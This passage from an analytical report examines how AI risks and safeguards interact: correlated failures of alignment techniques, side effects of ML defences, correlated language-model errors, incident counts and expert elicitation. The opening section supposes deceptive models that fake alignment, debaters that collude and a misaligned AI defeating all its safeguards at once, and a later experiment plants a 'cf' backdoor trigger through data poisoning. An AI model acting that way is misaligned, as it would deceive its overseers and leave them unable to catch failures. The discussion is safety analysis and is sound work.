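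Causes in different columns can also be linked. An intense race between developers might make them less willing to accept a safety tax and also produce sudden jumps in capability. Refusing the tax would rule out Scientist AI, and the sudden jumps could defeat weak-to-strong generalisation, so two approaches with an overlap of zero could still fail together.

This also weakens the case for combining debate with representation engineering. Representation engineering may fail if a model is deceptive, and debate may fail if the debaters collude. A model that pretends to be aligned would presumably also be willing to collude with another model like it. Both safeguards could then fail, but the count would include neither deception nor collusion, because each is marked with an X for only one of the two techniques.

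### Causes missing from the list

Dung and Mai chose general failure modes, which affect many kinds of technique, because these are the most likely to make techniques fail together. They left out specific ones, such as debaters finding it as easy to persuade a judge of a falsehood as of the truth. Leaving these out makes some techniques look more alike than they are. For example, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, but a longer list of failure modes would probably show differences between them.

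Other omissions make techniques look more independent than they are. Dung and Mai mention that every technique depends on people who write the safety code and on hardware that can malfunction. Adding a column for each of these two causes of failure would raise every number in the table of pairs by two, including the zeros for Scientist AI.

An assessor who compares only how safeguards work may also overlook that some cases are hard for all of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured joint failures among safeguards for language models and found that the difficulty of each case accounted for 71% of the association among most pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that programs written by different AI models fail the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

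### Giving causes different weights

Safety engineers have long used lists of causes to estimate the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation and staff training. Each yes earns points, and the total determines the beta factor, which for sensors and valves is between 1% and 10%.

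Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, compared such estimates with what happened in practice. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and common-cause ones. On that basis they recommend beta factors between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, all above the checklist's maximum. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

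Hauge and colleagues also criticise the checklist for being insensitive. An operator usually has to improve several answers before the beta factor changes, so separating two components better might not change the estimate.

They propose checklists in which each cause has a weight, based mainly on how often it appeared in the failure records. For shutdown valves, design accounts for 45% of the total weight, operation and maintenance for 35%, and the environment for 20%. The user multiplies each weight by a factor for the quality of the defences, which ranges from 3 if there are none to 0.1 if they have a documented, strong effect. The user then adds the results and uses the sum to adjust the average beta factor, which is 12% for these valves.

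Suppose the defences against every cause are average (a factor of 1), except for one cause that has no defence. The beta factor rises from 12% to 12.7% if that cause has a weight of 3%, but to 15.6% if it is the critical response time of the valves, which has a weight of 15%. Simply counting the gaps would treat these two cases as equal.

Even with good records, the estimated beta factor depends on the formula used. Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures among level transmitters, 13 of which happened in three common-cause events. One standard formula divides 13 by 54 and gives a beta factor of 24%. Another counts each event as two failures, although one involved nine, and gives 13%. The results also varied a lot between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

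Dung and Mai had no comparable failure records for alignment techniques, so any weights would have been guesses. They could still have asked experts for a rough probability for each column, which would at least have made the assumption of equal weights visible.

AI poses a further problem that valves don't, because an AI could look for ways to make its safeguards fail together. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break all its safeguards at once, which would push the correlation between their failures towards 1. It answers that the AI wouldn't know exactly which safeguards its developers had put in place. That gives some protection, but less for techniques like these seven, which researchers have described publicly and which an AI could have read about during training.

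## What have experiments measured about interactions between AI risks?

Researchers can fill some cells of a matrix by training a model, changing one thing about it and measuring the effect on several risks. So far they have done this mostly for technical problems in machine learning, such as models that leak their training data, and they can't rerun a race between AI companies this way.

### Defences with side effects

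Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk makes a model more or less vulnerable to another. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security.) They pair seven defences with eight risks:

- Evasion: an attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it.
- Poisoning: an attacker adds harmful records to the training data.
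- Model theft: an attacker copies a model, for instance by training another one on its answers.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- Data reconstruction: an attacker recovers the training records themselves.
- Attribute inference: an attacker works out a sensitive detail, such as someone's race.
- Distribution inference: an attacker works out a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women.
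- Discrimination: the model treats some groups worse than others.

Among the defences, adversarial training means training a model on manipulated inputs, and differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Watermarking trains the model on odd examples so that its owner can later recognise a copy. Fingerprinting also identifies copies, but by comparing features that the models already have.

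In the table below, a plus means the risk rises as the defence becomes more effective, and a minus means the risk falls. The signs follow the survey's discussion of each pair. A ± means the results conflict, and a question mark means the survey lists the pair as unexplored.

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Model theft | Membership inf. | Data reconstr. | Attribute inf. | Distribution inf. | Discrimination |
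|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | − | + | ± | + | + | ? | + | + |
| Outlier removal | − | − | ? | + | ? | + | ? | + |
| Watermarking | ? | + | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Fingerprinting | + | ? | − | + | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Differential privacy | ± | ± | ? | − | − | − | ± | + |
| Fairness constraints | + | + | ? | + | ? | ± | ± | − |
| Explanations | + | + | + | + | + | + | ? | ± |

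Of the 42 pairs with an answer, 26 have a plus and nine have a minus. In seven of the nine with a minus, the defence is reducing the risk it was designed to reduce, as when adversarial training reduces evasion. Most of the known side effects are therefore harmful, although researchers may be more inclined to look for harmful side effects than beneficial ones.

The evidence behind the signs is uneven. Duddu and colleagues found no studies of how watermarking affects the four privacy risks, so they inferred those signs from studies of poisoning, which also plants unusual records in the training data. Fingerprinting has pluses because some fingerprinting methods only work on models that are already vulnerable. Fingerprinting itself can't make a model more vulnerable, because it doesn't change the model.

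The rows of this table are defences, not risks, so it isn't strictly a risk interaction matrix. A developer can use it to see that fixing one risk may worsen another, but it can't show that one risk causes another.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues suggest that two common causes, overfitting and memorisation, underlie these interactions. A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record $i$:

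$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i)$$

If a model classifies a record correctly 95% of the time when trained on it, but only 20% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.75. Such a model has memorized the record instead of learning a general rule.

The survey then lists eight factors that affect overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set and of the model. For each defence and each risk, it records which factors are associated with more of it and which with less. If a factor moves a defence and a risk in the same direction, the prediction is a plus, and otherwise a minus. Dung and Mai's failure modes also yield a table of pairs, but the survey's factors have a direction, so they can be used to predict that a defence will help.

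The best-known example is adversarial training, which protects against evasion but makes membership inference easier. Normal training minimises the model's error on each record. Adversarial training first finds the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and then minimises the error on the changed record:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

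Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is its error on record $x_i$ with the correct label $y_i$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. To do well, the model has to give the right answer throughout a small region around every training record. Training bends the decision boundary to fit those regions, and the model memorises the manipulated examples. As a result, individual records have more influence on the model, and it behaves more differently on them than on records it has never seen. An attacker can use that difference to tell who was in the training data, which matters if the data came from a source such as a dating app. More training data reduces the problem, while a larger model makes it worse.

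The factors predict this result less clearly than that explanation suggests. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four of them, including the amount of training data, move the two in opposite directions, which predicts better privacy. The other two, the size of the model and the difference between its behaviour on training records and on other records, predict worse privacy. Duddu and colleagues resolve such conflicts by using expert knowledge to pick the dominant factor, which for most inference attacks is that difference in behaviour. This gives the right answer here, but being free to choose the dominant factor makes it easier to explain a known result than to predict a new one. They also report that their guideline doesn't cover 11 of the 42 known pairs, mostly because those pairs share too few factors.

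### Two predictions and their tests

Duddu and colleagues tested two of the 14 unexplored pairs, both with census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

They predicted that fairness constraints would make data reconstruction harder, because a fair model's answers reveal less about which group a person belongs to. With ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, and the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes the benefit disappeared, because the attack already did badly against the ordinary model (0.93 and 0.95). They had predicted this too, but it means that the same cell should hold a minus for one dataset and a blank for another.

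The other prediction was that explanations would make distribution inference easier. Here, an explanation lists how much each attribute influenced an answer. The attacker used only the explanations to guess whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share. For most of the other shares, the attacker guessed better than chance. When the alternative was 10%, the attacker was right about half the time against the smallest model. Against the largest, it was right 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of explanation.

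The test showed that explanations leak information about the training data, but it compared the attack with random guessing, not with an attack that uses the model's ordinary answers. Those answers may leak the same information, in which case publishing explanations would add little to the risk. This weakens the test as evidence for the plus in the table.

### What Amulet measured

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for running such tests in a uniform way. Two of the three researchers also wrote the survey. Amulet covers the same eight risks. It has ready-made attacks for seven of them, and for the eighth, discrimination, it measures differences between groups. It comes with image and census datasets, and the researchers later added text data and Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They used Amulet to measure four side effects.

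The first was the effect of adversarial training on attribute inference, for which the survey had tentatively predicted a decrease. Waheed and colleagues found no consistent change. On census data, with the strongest training, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% in guessing race and from 65.1% to 67.4% in guessing sex. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% and then fell to 67.8% as the training became stronger, with standard errors of three to six points. The researchers treat changes under five points as insignificant and draw no firm conclusion.

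For adversarial training and model theft, the survey reported an increase in the usual case. Waheed and colleagues measured how often the stolen copy gives the same answer as the original. They compared weaker with stronger adversarial training but didn't include theft from an undefended model in that experiment. Their separate experiment on outlier removal did include it, which allows a rough comparison:

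| Dataset | No defence | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Images of clothes | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Images of animals and vehicles | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to steal. But compared with no defence, the weakest training seems to make copying slightly harder on all four datasets, and the strongest makes it clearly easier on only two. The two experiments may differ in their settings, so this comparison is only suggestive. The 99.7% result for faces is also of little value to a thief, because the defended model was right only 66% of the time.

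Outlier removal had no meaningful effect on model theft. Removing up to 40% of the census records cut the model's accuracy from 84.6% to 77.6%, but the stolen copy still agreed with the model 99% of the time. The survey had no entry for this pair, so the null result fills a gap.

The clearest result is on differential privacy and poisoning, where the survey had found conflicting evidence. The attacker inserts a meaningless trigger, "cf", into some of the 67,349 training texts and gives those texts a chosen label. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives that label to new texts containing the trigger.

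| Poisoned texts | Success without defence | With looser privacy | With stricter privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, so the noise it adds hides the effect of a handful of poisoned texts. Thousands of them all push the model in the same direction, and their combined effect gets through despite the limit on each one. A researcher who measured correctly would therefore enter a strong minus in the table if they tested only 67 poisoned texts, but a zero if they tested only 3,367.

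Waheed and colleagues conclude that the strength and direction of these interactions vary so much with the dataset, model and settings that developers need to measure them directly. Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy, so it can't measure their combined side effects.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

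When many organisations rely on the same or similar models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, one flaw can affect all of them at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the influential component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how alike the models are. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models) and Helm (71 models), and had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

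Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared company added 6.6. But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, 13.5 points more than two average models. A shared company adds only 2.2 points. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore protect less than it seems to.

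When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An assessor who used public documents to fill in a table of shared components would miss a pair like this.

Shared errors also weaken oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

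Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have been in the training data. In *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), models from the same three families misjudged the cultural priorities of people in nine countries in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.97.

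Copies of a single model are less diverse than their number suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $N$ forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

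Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, a group of ten was right 68% of the time, no better than one model alone (70%).

### Hard questions as a common cause

Kim and colleagues measured whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Correlated failure is slightly different, because it concerns whether models are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would predict. That result depends heavily on how chance is defined.

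Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would get the same 9% of questions wrong. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both get the same 13% wrong. Differences in difficulty are enough to make the failures correlated.

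Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank a great deal and, for some pairs, became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of joint failures look independent.

This doesn't prove that the models are diverse. An analyst has to infer which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot that all the models share will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of developers, models still clustered by family and developer after the adjustment. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is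 real there, but they can't tell whether the same is true of Helm.

The figure an assessor needs depends on the decision. A hospital that uses two models to check each other should look at the unadjusted rate of joint failure, because it suffers whenever both are wrong, whether the case was hard or the models are related. The adjusted figure is more useful for choosing a remedy. If hard cases cause most of the joint failures, replacing one model with one from another developer won't help much, and the hospital would do better to send those cases to a doctor.

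### Counting risks in incident reports

For whole categories of risk, the closest thing to measured interactions comes from databases of AI incidents, usually compiled from news reports. If privacy violations and fraud often occur in the same incident, that is some evidence that they are linked. But no one seems to have adequately counted how often risks occur together in these databases.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 1,901 incidents into the 24 MIT subdomains, but it gives each incident only one subdomain, so it cannot show which subdomains occur together. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, though it covers a much larger collection of news reports.

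Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents, allowing up to two harms and any number of failures for each. They describe lawyers who presented information in court that an AI system had made up and the lawyers hadn't checked. Neither failure would have caused the harm alone. Such combinations seem to be rare in the data. The individual failure counts add up to 557, so if every incident has at least one failure, at most 58 of the 499 have more than one. News reports may not include enough detail to reveal a second failure.

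Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, do publish some counts of pairs, for 1,331 incidents involving children. Each incident has one main failure and up to one harm to an individual child. They highlight the pairs below, but don't compare them with what chance would produce. The last column does this by multiplying the two totals and dividing by 1,331:

| Main failure (total) | Harm to the child (total) | Both | Expected by chance |
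|---|---|---|---|
| Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) | Dignity and identity (475) | 147 | 142 |
| Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) | Psychological (409) | 117 | 122 |
| Overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design (146) | Psychological (409) | 49 | 45 |

All three counts are close to chance. These pairs are common because their members are common, and the counts are no evidence that the failure and the harm go together. (The coders also agreed only moderately about which failure to record.)

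Jiao and colleagues also find that harm to a child's dignity often accompanies the spread of toxic content in society, their strongest pairing. But their scheme requires both an individual and a societal harm for each incident, so one event can be counted under two headings. When pupils in a Spanish town circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the same images counted as both sexualisation and toxic content. Overlapping categories can produce this kind of false positive in any matrix.

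Even with several labels per incident, a database of harms would give a distorted picture because it leaves out the systems that caused none. Of the auditor's 100 chatbots in the first section, ten leak data, ten state falsehoods and six do both, which is a strong correlation. An incident database would contain only the 14 chatbots with at least one failure. Chance would then produce about seven with both ($10 \times 10 / 14$), so the six would look like a slight negative correlation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that underreporting is systemic, so totals are at best a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

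### From models to societies

The risks in the survey and in Amulet belong mainly to four of the 24 MIT subdomains: privacy, security, unfair discrimination and lack of robustness. These four form six of the 276 possible pairs of subdomains. Even for these six, the experiments measure how a defence affects a risk, which is only indirect evidence of how one risk affects another.

Researchers can also train a model ten times and average the results, while a society goes through an AI race only once, and its people react to what they see. The laboratory results still give a reason to distrust simple matrix entries for societal risks. If differential privacy can protect strongly against poisoning or not at all, depending on the number of poisoned texts, the effect of competition on regulation probably depends on circumstances too.

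The findings on correlated errors apply most directly to real use, because the same models make decisions about people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each use a language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$), but about 20% got none when the 20 employers used randomly chosen language models.

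But when Kim and colleagues changed the rules so that each employer hires one person and each applicant accepts one job, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if employers shared a single model. This was because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. The best-qualified applicants, however, were less likely to be hired than when employers used different up-to-date models. An assessor can measure the correlation between the models, but whether it harms applicants depends on how the job market works, and judging that still requires a model of the market or an expert's opinion.

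## Do experts' judgements about links between risks match events?

Nobody can run an experiment on most pairs of AI risks, so the entries in a matrix are usually experts' opinions. One research group has compared such opinions with real events, but its study covered global risks in general and did not include AI. The group's model fits the events of 2000 to 2012 somewhat better with the experts' links between risks than without them. Experiments on how well people judge the relation between two quantities are less encouraging. In one, people's estimates were off by an average of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

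### A model of spreading risks

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, used expert opinions from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report. More than 1,000 experts had rated the likelihood of 50 global risks over the next ten years on a scale of 1 to 5. Each had also named up to ten pairs of risks that influence each other, whereas experts in the current survey name what each risk triggers. Szymanski and colleagues treated two risks as linked if at least one expert named the pair. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which risks were active in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012.

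They compare their model to house fires in a city. Some houses catch fire by themselves, others catch fire from a burning neighbour, and every fire eventually ends. In the same way, a risk can start by itself, a linked risk that is already active can trigger it, and an active risk can end. The experts' average grade $L_i$ becomes a number between 0 and 1, $p_i = (L_i - 1)/4$. The chance that an inactive risk starts in a given month is then

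$$P(\text{start}) = 1 - (1 - p_i)^{\alpha + \beta n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of linked risks that were active the month before. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how often risks start by themselves, and $\beta$ sets how often they trigger each other. A third parameter, $\gamma$, sets how long they last: an active risk continues for another month with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^{\gamma}$.

Szymanski and colleagues chose the values that make the recorded events most probable. Converted to months, these are about 0.0030 for $\alpha$, 0.0012 for $\beta$ and 3.56 for $\gamma$. A risk with a middling grade of 3 then has a 0.2% chance of starting in a month when no linked risk is active, and a 0.7% chance when six are. Once it starts, it lasts about a year on average.

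### Did the links help?

The standard measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the events that happened. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Model | Experts' likelihood grades | Experts' links | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| With links | Yes | Yes | −415.6 |
| Without links | Yes | No | −420.1 |
| Uniform | No, all risks alike | No, all pairs alike | −437.1 |

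A difference of 4.5 means the recorded events are about 90 times as probable with the links as without them ($e^{4.5} \approx 90$). The links add only one parameter, $\beta$, and a useless parameter would improve the fit by at least this much in fewer than 1% of cases.

The likelihood grades helped much more than the links did. The model that uses the grades but no links beats the uniform model by 17 points. So the test is better evidence that the experts knew something about single risks than that they knew how risks are linked.

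Szymanski and colleagues also weighted each link by how many experts had named the pair. Weighted links fitted the events no better than links recorded only as present or absent. The number of votes may not reflect the strength of the effect, or 13 years of events may be too few to show that it does. Either way, the test gives no reason to treat a link with many votes as a strong one.

### What the likelihoods include

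In the model without links, the experts' grades translate almost directly into probabilities, so a grade of 3 means roughly an even chance within ten years. Szymanski and colleagues are too generous in calling the grades "excellent estimates" of these probabilities, because the experts were grading risks for the decade after 2013 and the events come from earlier years. The match may only mean that the experts expected the future to look like the recent past.

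When links between risks are added to the model, the chance that a grade-3 risk starts by itself within ten years falls from 47% to 22%, because other risks now account for many of the starts. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that the experts' likelihoods cover both risks that start by themselves and risks that others trigger, and that the experts couldn't separate the two. An assessor who adds the effect of the links to such a likelihood will count the triggered cases twice. The same could happen with the Delphi estimates of Saeri and colleagues.

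The links hardly change which risks look most important. Szymanski and colleagues calculated how many other risks each risk would trigger, and severe income disparity came first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances, greenhouse gas emissions and water supply crises. The same four risks lead the ranking by likelihood grade alone. This is partly because the model assumes that a risk with a high grade also lasts longer, which gives it more time to trigger others. Some lower-ranked risks are exceptions, such as cyberattacks, which often start by themselves but trigger few other risks.

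### Reasons to doubt the result

The biggest problem is that the test doesn't show whether the experts chose the right pairs. One vote out of a thousand was enough to link a pair, and the experts linked 515 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 42%. The average risk is linked to about 21 of the other 49, so when more risks are active overall, more of its linked risks will tend to be active too. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, many economic risks were active at once. A model with almost any dense set of links might pick up such years, even if the risks had a common cause and didn't trigger each other.

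One way to test the experts' links would be to keep the likelihood grades, place the 515 links at random among the 1,225 pairs of risks, and see how much worse the model fits. Szymanski and colleagues describe no model that does this. Their uniform model treats all pairs alike, but it also drops the grades, so its poor fit can't be attributed specifically to ignoring the links.

The test also compares the experts' answers with events from before the survey. The Forum published the answers in 2013, and an expert who had just lived through a financial crisis would naturally link bank failures to unemployment. Finding that link in the events of 2008 shows that the expert remembered the crisis. A fair test of foresight would use events from after the survey.

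Szymanski and colleagues used their own judgement to decide when each risk was active. This is easy enough for a terrorist attack, but it's hard to say in which month "severe income disparity" began. If one news story led them to mark two risks as active, the two would seem linked whether or not either caused the other. They found that random errors in the likelihood grades make little difference, but their check didn't cover the event record or the links.

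Few of the record's 7,800 entries (50 risks times 156 months) can show whether one risk triggered another. Only the months in which a risk started provide that evidence, and most risks stayed either active or inactive for long periods.

The result is also limited as a guide to AI risks because the links have no direction, so the test can't show that experts know which risk triggers which. In addition, the 2013 list includes cyberattacks, digital misinformation and nanotechnology, but not AI.

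Ellinas, Allan and Coombe object to the survey itself in *Evaluating the role of risk networks in risk identification, classification and emergence*. In the Forum's 2017 version, respondents had to name three to six pairs of risks that were "most strongly connected". Ellinas and colleagues argue that limiting the number of pairs distorts the network, and that respondents might connect two risks either because one causes the other or because they are similar. They think these problems undermine the 2015 analysis, however rigorous its mathematics.

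Ellinas and colleagues propose calculating the links instead. They took 143 risks reported by 15 insurance firms, described each with up to 24 tags such as "cyber" or "climate", and linked risks that share tags. One firm had rated European data protection rules as a low-impact risk, but they ranked fourth for the number of other risks they would set off. But Ellinas and colleagues assume that the more similar two risks are, the more likely one is to set off the other. They don't compare their network with events, so it has even less evidence behind it than the one they criticise.

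### Later studies of the same model

The follow-up studies add detail but don't supply the missing test. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, used the model to simulate fires in an imaginary city. When they fitted the model to the simulated records, they recovered the values they had put in, and the typical error halved each time the amount of data quadrupled. This shows that the fitting procedure works if the world behaves like the model, but whether it does is still in doubt.

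In the simulations, the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had larger errors than the others, which is a weakness because these two parameters separate risks that start by themselves from risks that others trigger. A record of fires shows when each house caught fire but not why, so too high an estimate of $\alpha$ can make up for too low an estimate of $\beta$.

Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, fitted the model again with the Forum's 2017 list and events up to August 2017:

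| | 2013 list | 2017 list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 50 | 30 |
| Linked pairs | 515 of 1,225 (42%) | 275 of 435 (63%) |
| $\alpha$ (starting by itself) | 0.0030 | 0.0053 |
| $\beta$ (triggering by a linked risk) | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| Triggered starts for each start by itself | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The last row implies that, over the long run in the model, other risks trigger about three quarters of all starts. This is not a strong argument for studying interactions, because nobody observed which starts were triggered and the figure depends on the two parameters that are hardest to tell apart.

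Niu and colleagues also switched off one risk at a time in the model to see which other risks it influenced most. These were always risks that experts had linked to it. They present this as a way to distinguish causes from correlations, but risks in the model can influence each other only through the experts' links, so almost no other result was possible.

They fitted the model to the whole period using the 2017 links, although they could have run a real forecasting test with the links from 2013 and more than four years of later events.

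The change in $\beta$ also casts doubt on an earlier claim. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Researchers Model Global Risk Across Multiple Systems* (2015), Szymanski describes the separate probabilities of starting and triggering as "quite static", which would make the Forum's yearly assessment of them unnecessary. But $\beta$ is 2.6 times as high for the 2017 list, perhaps partly because that list is shorter and merges many of the old risks. If so, the strength of the links depends on how the list was drawn up, just as merging two categories changed the ranking in the small matrix of AI risks.

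### Which questions work best?

Other evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review different ways of asking people how two uncertain quantities are related. Much of their comparison relies on an experiment by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler from 2000, in which business students judged pairs such as height and weight, or the prices of two stocks. The table uses height and weight as its example:

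| Format | What the expert is asked | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How strongly are height and weight correlated, from −1 to 1? | Most accurate, though other researchers call it unreliable |
| Verbal scale | Is the relation very strong, weak, absent, negative? (seven steps) | Good accuracy, few contradictions |
| Concordance | Of two random men, how likely is the taller to be the heavier? | Reasonably accurate, few contradictions |
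| Conditional probability | If a man is taller than the median, how likely is he to be heavier than the median? | Fourth of six in accuracy, many contradictions |
| Joint probability | How likely is a man to be in the bottom 30% for both? | Least accurate, often impossible answers |

The good result for the verbal scale is encouraging for matrices that use words, but the poor result for conditional probabilities counts against cross-impact analysis, which fills its cells with them. The two best-known alternatives to conditional probabilities are hard to use for AI risks. Concordance requires drawing two cases from a population and comparing them, and there is no population of AI races to draw from. Correlation is difficult to picture for two events that may each happen only once.

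Researchers disagree about whether to ask experts for correlations, even where correlations make sense. Werner and colleagues cite work in which trained statisticians had trouble estimating a correlation from a scatterplot. They say other studies got better results mainly because the participants knew enough statistics, which many experts on AI policy or security may not.

Conditional probabilities can be made easier to estimate. In one study, the contradictions became much rarer when participants could see a table of joint probabilities. Experts in a series of nuclear safety studies got used to the format with training. People can also be told that one quantity is higher than they expected and asked what they now expect of the other. For example, they might be told that women in a country live longer than they thought, then asked how long men there live. In a comparison of several formats,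 this one was the most accurate and produced no contradictions.

A verbal scale can also have fixed meanings. Engineers who study human error use one to estimate how likely a worker is to fail at task B after failing at task A:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{1 + K \cdot P(B)}{K + 1}$$

Here $K$ is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If the worker normally fails at B 1% of the time, a first failure raises that chance to 6%, 15% or 51%. The values of $K$ are a convention and may be wrong, but with them two assessors who write "medium" mean the same thing.

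### Common mistakes

Werner and colleagues warn of "confusion of the inverse", in which people mix up the probability of A given B with that of B given A. Suppose a company has 100 security failures and ten leaks of private data, and nine of the leaks result from a security failure. The chance that a leak came from a security failure is 90%, but the chance that a security failure leads to a leak is only 9%. An expert who thinks about known leaks could easily enter 90% in the cell that should hold 9%.

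People also see correlations that aren't there, because striking cases come to mind easily. They tend to overestimate how likely two events are to happen together. These mistakes could all make the links between AI risks look stronger than they are.

An expert can give correlations that are each plausible but can't all be true. If an expert gives risk A a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) has an example with only four quantities and six pairs, where the model had to change one of the expert's answers to fit the other five. It recommends showing experts the range that their other answers allow and asking them to reconsider. With the 276 pairs of MIT subdomains, an expert would probably need software to stay consistent.

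### How large are the errors?

In *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) asked nine graduate students and five researchers how emissions from power plants relate to air pollution in Alabama. Most of the questions were about the effect of one group of plants after allowing for others. The participants received the data a week in advance and discussed it at a half-day workshop. Half answered with conditional probabilities. The other half estimated one correlation directly and then judged how large the others were in comparison. The groups swapped methods for a second dataset, in which the experimenters had altered the correlations and made one negative.

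| Average error | Real data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Correlation and ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |

An error of 0.4 is large. Always answering "no correlation" would give an average error equal to the average size of the true correlations, so these estimates are worse than assuming independence unless that average is above 0.4. The questions were harder than those in an ordinary matrix, which doesn't ask experts to allow for other risks. But the participants had data, which experts on AI risks mostly lack.

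Asking for correlations worked much better only with the real data, which made more physical sense. People may have relied on their understanding of pollution, which helped when the data agreed with it. If so, experts may do worst on links that contradict their expectations, which are the links a matrix would be most useful for finding.

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also found that people who are good at estimating single uncertain quantities aren't necessarily good at estimating how those quantities are related. A strong forecasting record therefore doesn't by itself qualify someone to fill in a matrix. But giving more weight to participants who had judged dependence well did improve the combined estimate.

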